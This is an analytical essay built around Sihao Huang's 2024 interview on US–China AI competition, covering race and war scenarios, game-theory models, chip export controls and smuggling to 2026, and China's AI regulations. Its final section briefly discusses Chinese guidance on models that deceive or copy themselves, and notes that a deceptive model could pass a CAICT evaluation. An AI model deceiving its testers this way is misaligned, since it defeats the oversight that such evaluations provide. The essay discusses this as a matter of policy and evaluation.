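# Sihao Huang on US–China AI competition and careers that need knowledge of both AI and China

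## How Huang thinks AI competition could lead to war

Sihao Huang researches semiconductor policy and how China governs artificial intelligence (AI). In mid-2024 he was a fellow at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and a doctoral student at Oxford.

In July of that year, Huang gave an interview to Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. The episode has two titles, one about "navigating the geopolitics" of US–China AI competition and the other Rodriguez's *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war* (2024). Only a small part of the interview is about war. It runs for roughly two hours and twenty minutes, of which about twelve minutes cover the idea of a race and a few more, much later, cover the chance of a nuclear strike. Most of the rest is about chips, Chinese regulation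 and diplomacy.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Huang also speaks of transformative AI, which could change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution, and of an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. In a race dynamic, each side cuts back on safety for fear that the other will get ahead.

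### Two routes to conflict

Huang thinks the biggest downside of a race is recklessness. He compares it to a scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which the physicists fear that their bomb could start a chain reaction that destroys the world, but have no time to keep checking the calculation because they also fear a German bomb.

Huang's near-term example is a weapon system that reacts within a second, where a human needs minutes, but is unreliable and sometimes kills its own users or people nobody meant to kill. If China fields it, American commanders who wait for human approval will lose any exchange decided by speed, so the United States may feel forced to field one too. Each side then has weapons it does not trust, and it trusts the other side's even less. A malfunction on either side can draw fire before anyone understands what happened, so a war can start without anyone wanting one. This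 does not require AGI, because a fast but mediocre system is enough.

The other route to war is through an intelligence explosion, which Huang sets in 2040. In his scenario, AI systems are approaching human ability in almost every domain. Their owners could immediately put them to work on science and AI research at vast scale, because the chips used to train them would be free to run them. Huang wants Chinese leaders to talk to the rest of the world before deciding whether to go ahead. He also worries that if the Americans were about to go ahead, an official in Beijing might conclude that this would make the United States dominant for the rest of history, and might prefer to gamble on a nuclear attack. Huang called this "a very particular circumstance", an instance of the wider rule that large upsets in power destabilise international politics.

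The nuclear scenario is the least convincing part of Huang's argument. The United States could retaliate, so a first strike makes sense only to a leader who thinks permanent subordination is about as bad as national destruction, or who expects to avoid retaliation. A leader that frightened has less risky options, such as hacking or bombing a data centre, and most later writing on the subject is about those options.

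Huang would like the United States, China and other countries (he names India and Mozambique) to have their hands on the "button" together, so that nobody starts an intelligence explosion without general agreement. This assumes there will be a recognisable moment of decision. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, doubted this on *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the American think tank Brookings. He said that no switch will flip when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it exists already. If he is right, it is somewhat reassuring that a rival would struggle to know when to strike, but governments would struggle just as much to know when to consult each other.

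### The prisoner's dilemma

Huang describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Huang gave no numbers, so the ones below are only an illustration. They show what one side receives.

| This side's choice | Other side cautious | Other side hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 0 |
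| Hasty | 4 | 1 |
| Hasty, and loses 1.5 points in another negotiation | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Without the last row, each side always scores one point more by hurrying (4 instead of 3 if the other side is cautious, 1 instead of 0 if it hurries). Both sides therefore hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been cautious.

Huang's remedy is what diplomats call issue linkage. If the two governments are also negotiating over something else, such as trade, each can make its concessions there depend on the other's restraint in AI. If a government would lose more than one point in the other negotiation by being hasty in AI, caution becomes its better choice whatever the other side does. The last row shows this for a loss of 1.5 points.

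The penalty works only if somebody notices the haste. If inspectors catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed two points to have the same effect, and if they catch it one time in ten, it must exceed ten. The side that imposes the penalty usually loses something too, since cancelling a trade deal hurts both parties. Linkage therefore needs verification, which Huang lists alongside it.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the stakes. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a formal model of two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which stands for catastrophes such as loss of control over the system or new weapons of mass destruction. When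 only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, again only as an illustration, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. Above 16, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution is stable because neither gains by breaking it.

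But mutual haste is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate faces the shared danger either way and may as well try to win. For both to choose caution, each government must fear catastrophe and also believe that the other is holding back. This result assumes that a second hasty country adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as an assumption that could change. If it adds a lot, caution could be the right response even to a reckless rival.

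They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided that the countries gain more from steady development than from haste in the meantime. In the model, that likelihood stays fixed. If it rises as the technology matures, an agreement will be easiest to keep early on and hardest close to the moment Huang describes, so waiting until 2040 to negotiate would be a poor plan. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the contest as a series of moves between the two countries and also finds that shared risks could create room for cooperation.

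### Three ways out of a race

Huang thinks a country can avoid a race by being so far ahead that it has no close rival. He wants the United States to pursue such a lead through export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

It can also coordinate, by which Huang means holding talks about risk, linking AI to other issues, and using technical means to check whether the other side is building systems above an agreed threshold. His precedents come from the Cold War. In the Joint Verification Experiment, for example, American and Soviet scientists worked together on checking nuclear tests. He points out that in 1945, a world with few nuclear powers and no further use of the bomb would have looked very unlikely. Still, he is not optimistic. The first Industrial Revolution brought colonial extraction and mass death, even though societies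 had a century or more to adjust.

A country can also convince its rival that losing would not be so bad. The leading country might promise in advance to share the windfall from transformative AI, and make that promise believable by helping poorer countries use AI now.

These remedies are hard to combine. A growing American lead removes the American reason to hurry, but it also drives the official in Beijing to consider a strike. A government that withholds chips today to keep its lead will find it hard to persuade anyone that it will share something far more valuable later. Huang reports that Chinese diplomats at the United Nations have already accused a certain developed country of seeking hegemony through exclusive technological clubs. A promise to share also holds only as long as somebody can enforce it, and nobody could do so under permanent dominance.

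Rodriguez did not raise this objection with Huang, but Huang's remarks suggest he would probably reply that a lead gives the United States time. He credits the export controls with letting the country slow down and regulate without a competitor close behind, and he wants talks to continue during that time so that commitments are in place "if the gap ever closes". On this reading, the lead is temporary, and its value depends on how the government uses it.

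That is a fair defence of a moderate lead. A lead of a year or two leaves room for testing and negotiation, and probably frightens nobody into war. It is a much weaker defence of being "strictly dominant", Huang's phrase for the aim, and weaker still if the leader uses the time to go faster. The lead may also be short. In mid-2024 Huang estimated that China was one and a half to two years behind, and in June 2026 Edelman told Brookings that the American lead was three, six or eighteen months, depending on who is asked.

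### Do the two countries run the same race?

All of this assumes that the two countries are racing, a claim Huang was already careful to qualify. He said that engineers in Shenzhen are anxious to catch up with the Americans and that the Chinese government wants to win, but that an engineer at Google DeepMind thinks mostly about Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang also found that many Chinese labs saw themselves as makers of consumer products and had less of Silicon Valley's ambition to build superintelligence.

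Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made that difference his main point two years later. He said American labs are fixated on AGI, while Chinese policy aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In his view, talking about a single race "flattens everything". Edelman agreed that the word "race" oversimplifies and thought people in Washington often use it to justify policies after the fact, though he granted that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China". The researchers Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also deny that the two countries are running the same race.

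Others agree that the US and China are competing over AI but disagree about the kind of competition it is. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Washington is preparing for a short race to AGI when the real contest is a long one to spread AI through the economy. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, questions whether the race has a finish line, because new weapons have historically spread fast to every country able to build them, and software is easier to copy than weapons.

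If that is right, no country can gain permanent dominance, and the motive for a first strike disappears. Hasty military automation remains a danger, because fear of a faster opponent is enough to cause it.

However, leaders may believe the race has a finish line when it does not, and act on that belief. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that would push a state towards attacking a rival before the rival gets AGI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the paper under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concluded that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, and that experts who explain its power to policymakers may therefore be adding to the risk.

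Huang wants Western governments to make the stakes clear to Chinese leaders. In the RAND model, this would give China more reason to cooperate if its leaders came to fear the shared harm, but less if they came to want the prize for winning. Unfortunately, the same facts about what AI can do support both reactions.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

The best-known proposal for handling the danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published eight months after the interview by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from much the same fear as Huang. They argue that a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) has reason to fear for its survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so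 it will try to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks, and end with physical strikes on data centres. To keep this escalation under control, Hendrycks and colleagues want both governments to understand these steps in advance and companies to build large data centres away from cities. Huang hopes to remove the rival's reason to attack, whereas they would make the threat of attack explicit and rely on it to deter anyone from seeking a monopoly. Their argument counts against his preference for dominance, because they think seeking dominance provokes the sabotage.

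The nuclear comparison is loose because MAIM has a state threaten to attack first, over something its rival is still building, rather than hit back after an attack. The state must therefore know how far the rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows. A government may miss the decisive project, or misread the evidence and bomb a harmless one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered their critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the task is to add stabilising measures. That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to see, and Huang's agreements need that information just as much.

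RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within weeks of its release. Mazarr has since set out an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances between the two governments, and resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a shock. His approach resembles the coordination and reassurance that Huang describes, but leaves out the dominance.

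*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy based almost entirely on resilience. It attributes the danger to the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The strategy aims to ensure that the United States could survive coming second, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would harden its AI industry against disruption and prepare counters to any AI-enabled forces a rival fields. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials who were confident that China could withstand an American breakthrough would have little reason to start a nuclear war over it. But Frelinger and Mueller address their strategy to the US government, which is trying to stay ahead of China and has little desire to give Beijing that confidence.

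## Chip export controls and China's AI progress, 2018 to 2026

When Huang spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2024, he thought the export controls were hurting Chinese AI and called compute its main bottleneck. In Beijing in mid-2023, he had heard of engineers who struggled to get chips and were combining old and new Nvidia processors, Huawei chips and even gaming graphics cards. Their training runs crashed every few days. A year later, several Chinese labs had enough Nvidia hardware to come close to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. Huang considered it an open question whether they could match GPT-5 or GPT-6.

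### The rules up to 2023

The United States began restricting sales of chip technology to Chinese companies such as Huawei around 2018. It then worked with the Netherlands to stop China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, a restriction in force since 2019. Lithography uses light to print circuits on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost 150 million dollars or more each. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) calls the EUV restrictions the clearest success of the controls.

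On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, went much further. It restricted the equipment and materials that Chinese factories needed to make 7 and 5 nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean newer generations of chipmaking). It also restricted the best AI chips, Nvidia's A100 and H100.

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it combined fast processing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made two chips with slower links for China, the A800 and H800. Their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. According to Huang, the slower links were meant to make it hard to join thousands of chips into one training cluster, while still letting Chinese firms run shopping apps and TikTok. Chinese labs still found ways to train efficiently on these chips.

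In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and adopted two other measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without it, a company could avoid the limit on TPP by selling several small, efficient chips in place of one large one.

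Nvidia's published figures give the following results.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| TPP (speed × 16) | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Processor area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

An exporter needed a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 far exceeds both thresholds. For weaker chips, the exporter had to notify the government if TPP was at least 2,400 and density at least 1.6, or if TPP was at least 1,600 and density at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it narrowly avoids even the notification requirement, as Nvidia plainly intended.

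Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the H20 can read them all about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user. The arithmetic for those 57 tokens uses under 3 per cent of the H20's computing capacity.

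With more users, the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. By the same rough calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. Training also processes a lot of text at once, which is why the H20 is poor for training but good for many kinds of everyday use. Huang concluded more generally that the line between harmless and harmful chips moves whenever developers change how they build and run models, so officials have to keep redrawing it.

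### Older chips and state money

Six days before the October 2023 rules came out, Huang and the policy analyst Bill Drexel published *China goes on the offensive in the chip war* in *Foreign Affairs*. Huang and Drexel (2023) warned that China was making unexpected progress on advanced processors despite the controls, and was also moving to dominate the market for "legacy" chips, the older kinds used in cars, household electronics and infrastructure. They argued that the United States could lose its lead in the best chips while coming to depend on China for the older ones.

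They wanted to keep tight controls on a small set of leading-edge technologies, close the loopholes, and extend the controls to the tools and materials behind them. They thought containment was impractical for legacy chips, so they recommended buying those from a wider range of allied countries and screening Chinese chips for security risks. In the interview, Huang added that China has a natural advantage in legacy chips. An electric car maker, for example, works closely with its chip suppliers, and in China those suppliers are nearby and cheap.

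To become self-sufficient in advanced chips, China would have to reproduce the work of specialised companies in Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. To build its own EUV machines, for example, it would have to make the mirrors and the machines that polish them. Huang thought China could probably do this around 2030 or later, at great cost.

China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has put in more than $100 billion over three rounds, and provinces and cities run their own funds. Some of the money was wasted. The city of Wuhan lost between $2 billion and $8 billion on HSMC, a company whose founders had almost no relevant background. HSMC unveiled an ASML machine with a ceremony and then used it to get a bank loan. Beijing arrested leading figures in the industry and then enlarged the fund, which Huang took as a sign of how determined the government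 was.

### Sales, smuggling and rented chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, and in July it allowed them again. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory bandwidth than the H20. On 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS began considering such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new rules limit TPP to 21,000 and memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rules left out, to 6,500 gigabytes per second.

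Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, list the conditions for selling the chips to China. Shipments may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, sellers must identify the end users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. They cite an estimate that China could buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make that year.

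At first China bought none of the chips. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on 30 April, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that the US commerce secretary had confirmed this the week before. Beijing had its own reasons to limit imports. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved some only if the buyer also bought a set share of Chinese chips.

In November a House committee released licence records, and CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the buyers included companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military firms. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and Tencent alone received approval for 150,000. But the entries, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped", as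 EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted. The records are therefore evidence of Chinese companies' demand for the chips but reveal little about how many were delivered.

Smuggling has probably mattered more. In 2024 Huang guessed that tens of thousands of banned chips had entered China, worth close to a billion dollars, and stressed how uncertain he was. Feith cites an estimate that by the end of 2025 smuggled chips had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and made up about a third of China's AI compute. That estimate covers another year and a half, so Huang may have been right about 2024, but the trade had grown well beyond the scale he described.

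In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia. The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that handled at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

Chinese companies can also use banned chips without importing them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computers rented abroad supply a quarter of China's AI compute, according to the same article. Some Chinese companies may have bought the chips outright for use abroad. Feith thinks their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia were able to buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, for months, because the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era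 rule in May 2025 without replacing it. BIS maintains that the ban never lapsed. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 treats the licence requirement for such subsidiaries as in force since 2023.

On 19 November 2026 a BIS rule on remote access took effect. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That limit equals about 760 H100s by the formula above. It applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over connected buildings. BIS also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers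 have 90 days to get a licence.

A weakness of the rule is that it depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers. A Chinese company could rent from several unconnected operators and stay under the limit at each. Even so, the rule is already affecting business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip analysts of that name, reports $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business.

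### China's own chips

Huang's forecast for Chinese factories has held up well. He estimated that China's output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, was between a tenth and a hundredth of the rest of the world's, and he expected the gap to last for some years. The Institute for Progress estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce computing power equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States.

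The Institute's estimate is consistent with the figures in Chan (2026), Kyle Chan's testimony to a House committee, once the difference in chip power is taken into account. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Feith puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, so those 750,000 would match the power of about 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's. Chan also reported that Chinese chips took 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025. Before 2023 Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more. Huawei has taken a large share of the market, but the market as a whole is short of chips.

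Huang was less accurate about the reason. He expected production to depend on machines China had stockpiled before the controls tightened. According to Feith, China still buys enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American ones through loopholes. It still lacks EUV machines, so its factories use older machines to expose each layer of a chip several times, which ruins more chips and raises costs. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but he thinks commercial use is probably years away. Huang's date of 2030 or later remains reasonable.

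### How far behind is China?

His view of Chinese models has proved less accurate. He estimated they were one and a half to two years behind and said they were not catching up very fast. Others were more pessimistic about China's prospects, including Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who told DW that the gap would probably widen as chips improved.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters. Raschka based his estimate on general benchmark scores, using Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot as the best open-weight model. In October, the research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and found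 open-weight models six to seven months behind. Kimi may therefore be nearly level on ordinary tests but further behind on difficult hacking. Neither estimate covers the stronger models that leading American labs have yet to release.

Huang counted from when OpenAI trained GPT-4, in the second half of 2022. If he had counted from its release in March 2023, he would have got about 16 months, which is a fairer comparison with Raschka's three months. The gap has still shrunk a great deal, and Chinese labs have gone well past GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

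In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. DeepSeek needed ingenuity to get so much from so few chips, but it also benefited from a badly drawn export rule. The H800 has nearly all the processing power of an H100, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the October 2023 rules.

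Chan lists other reasons why Chinese labs have kept close: smuggled chips, computers rented abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Distillation helps a follower catch up but does little to help it take the lead. Chan also thinks distillation cannot explain all the progress, because Chinese labs publish innovations that American researchers recognise as real.

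Huang described a "narrow" path by which China might overtake the United States. In that scenario, GPT-5 would disappoint and American investment would collapse, but Chinese companies would carry on because they had built profitable products and explored methods that need less compute. American investment has instead grown. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's account, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Chinese companies have concentrated on efficiency and on putting AI to use, as Huang expected, and that has brought them close behind the Americans.

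### Danger from behind the frontier

Huang argued that China could be a source of catastrophic risk even if it never led in AI. It could download a powerful American model, remove the safeguards and run it on its own chips. It could steal the weights (the trained parameters) of a closed model. Or it could build a small model for one dangerous purpose, such as hacking or biological design. Such a model might not need much compute, since AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less than a large language model.

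Huang expected Meta to give its best open Llama models away to China, but American companies now download Chinese open models. Lohn thinks theft has become more tempting because American labs hold back some models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and outsiders who want to know what these models can do have to steal them. But attackers do not always need to steal models. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, including Anthropic's, in a campaign against real victims, using old techniques but trying a great many of them with AI.

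Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of Huang's argument. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. A loss this small is to be expected if hacking depends mostly on general programming and reasoning skill.

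Moonshot deserves some credit for weakening its own product. But it published the weights on 4 November and cannot recall the copies. Anyone with enough chips and the missing material can now try to train the skill back in. Huang was right that a country can be dangerous even when it is behind. A lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity gives defenders only about that long to fix the vulnerabilities that the best closed models can find.

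There is less evidence for his third route, small specialised models. Someone with a program that predicts protein shapes would still have to do the laboratory work to make a weapon.

### Do the controls work?

Feith and Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, judge the controls by how much computing power China has. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire points out that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. After the United States cut off its access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and those were worse than the 2019 chip.

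McGuire calculates that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to equal Nvidia's output. Even with a generous estimate of how many would work, that would take 11 million wafers, compared with the 17 million TSMC makes each year for all its customers. He also expected Huawei's 2026 chips to be no better than its existing ones. So far he has been right. Feith says the Ascend 950PR still lags the H100, which came out in 2022.

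The critics mostly look at what Chinese companies achieve with the computing power they have. Chatham House argues that better algorithms and smuggling have undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It proposes adding controls, agreed with allies, on who can use powerful models and rent large amounts of compute. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun 2026, in Lawfare) argues, more ambitiously, that when foreign chips are scarce, Chinese companies rely more on domestic ones, which the state subsidises, and so have more reason to do what the state wants. One district of Beijing, for instance, refunds 40 per cent of computing costs to companies that use Chinese chips and 30 per cent to those that don't. Sun says these companies then copy American models to keep up, Washington responds with tighter controls, and the cycle repeats.

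A difference of ten percentage points seems too small to support so much of the argument. The Chinese government also discouraged purchases of the H200 even after the US allowed them, which counts against Sun's argument. If China will push its companies towards domestic chips either way, looser controls would do little to free them. China's response also undermines the US administration's case for selling the H200, which was partly that sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

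It is harder to tell whether the controls sped up China's chip industry. Feith notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance predates the chip controls. Chan agrees that the effort goes back decades but says the controls "kicked" it "into high gear". Both can be true, since China would have built a chip industry anyway, and Huawei and its partners now have a captive market and a reason to hurry.

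The controls have clearly kept China short of compute but failed to keep its best models far behind. Lennart Heim, a compute-policy researcher whom Sun cites, explains that this is possible because training one frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's computing power. The shortage has more effect on how many experiments a lab can run and how many users it can serve. It would matter far more in the intelligence explosion Huang fears, when each side would use its chips to run AI researchers. A country with a model only three months behind but a small fraction of the chips could then fall further behind very quickly.

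## China's AI rules and its talks with other countries, 2021 to 2026

China issued its first binding national rules on AI at the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Huang told 80,000 Hours that three sets of rules matter most because officials can enforce them. All three come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor.

### The three rules

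| Subject | Draft | Final | Agencies behind the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator |
| Synthetic media | January 2022 | November 2022 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | CAC and six others |

The first rule grew out of the Communist Party's backlash against Toutiao, a news app made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Party was used to deciding what people read, but Toutiao chose different articles for each reader, and its chief executive said the company did no editing. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, dates the backlash to 2017. The rule requires platforms to spread "positive energy" and adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to reflect government priorities.

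Officials addressed other complaints as they worked on the rule. After journalists and academics described how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous schedules, officials added protections for workers. They also banned excessive price discrimination and gave users the right to turn off personalised recommendations.

The rule also created a registry. Developers of algorithms that could sway public opinion must tell the government what training methods and data they used and assess the security of their own systems. Huang remembered this assessment as voluntary at first, but Sheehan lists it as a requirement. The two later rules use the same registry.

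The second rule covers deepfakes, which it calls "deep synthesis", a milder term that the technology company Tencent promoted. Providers must label synthetic images, audio and video that could mislead people, and users must register under their real names. Huang gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of Xi Jinping on a unicycle in Tiananmen Square. The provider can refuse the request and record it against the user's national ID. The CAC finished this rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

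Chatbots alarmed officials even more, because developers had trained them on so much of the Western internet. The April 2023 draft required providers to ensure that training data and answers were "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. If a model produced banned material, the provider had to retrain the model as well as filter the material out. Huang said providers had 30 days to do this, but the draft allowed three months.

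The final version, which Sheehan's paper calls "significantly less restrictive", has no such deadline and only requires providers to take effective measures to make their data more accurate. Huang attributed the change to industry lobbying, a weak economy after COVID, and the American lead in AI. The Chinese government also invests in AI companies, buys their products and supplies some of their computing power, so it bears part of the cost of any rule that slows them down.

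The final rule exempts companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public. Huang thinks Beijing did this to avoid holding back developers who were trying to catch up. The exemption is also compatible with censorship, since a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use does not spread forbidden ideas. But it leaves a serious safety gap, because a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally, or have it stolen, without ever offering a public service. The intelligence explosion that Huang fears would also begin inside a laboratory.

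### Can a censor make AI safe?

Huang believes that censorship is the main reason China regulated AI so early. The history of the third rule supports his view, because the CAC relaxed the rule's technical demands but kept its political ones. Sheehan agrees that controlling information is a central aim of all three rules, but he also takes their other provisions seriously, such as the protections for couriers.

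Much of the rules' wording is too vague to check. Nobody can establish that a huge collection of text is "true", for example. So in practice, Huang said, companies get into trouble after a public scandal or when an agency decides to investigate. He knew of companies that had collapsed because a product joked about Xi or contradicted the Party.

That fear gives Chinese developers a strong reason to learn how to control their models. Like Western companies, they train models on human ratings of their answers and attack them to find weaknesses. In China these attacks are called "blue-teaming" instead of the American "red-teaming", because red is China's own colour. Huang wanted Western governments to persuade Beijing to add research on catastrophic risks to this work. He thought the Party had its own reasons to agree, since Chernobyl and COVID showed how badly an accident can damage an authoritarian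 government.

In an early sign of interest, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, asked providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. But no agency could enforce this guidance.

China's registry, review before release and power to withdraw a product are useful against many dangers, so they would probably be easier to adapt to AI safety than its censorship tests. A censor mostly needs to know what a model will say to an ordinary user, while a safety tester needs to know what it can do, including things it might hide. Huang described an evaluation from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, that looked for signs of AI consciousness by checking whether a model appealed for rights or showed hostility to humanity. He doubted that such questions would reveal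 an ability to deceive, and a model good at deception would presumably pass.

The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an official worried about political security and a scientist worried about losing control of AI can support the same programme for "AI *ānquán*". Huang saw this as an opportunity for the scientists, who had taken up a term that already had the state's backing. The ambiguity also creates a risk for diplomats, because two governments can sign a statement about *ānquán* and mean different things by it.

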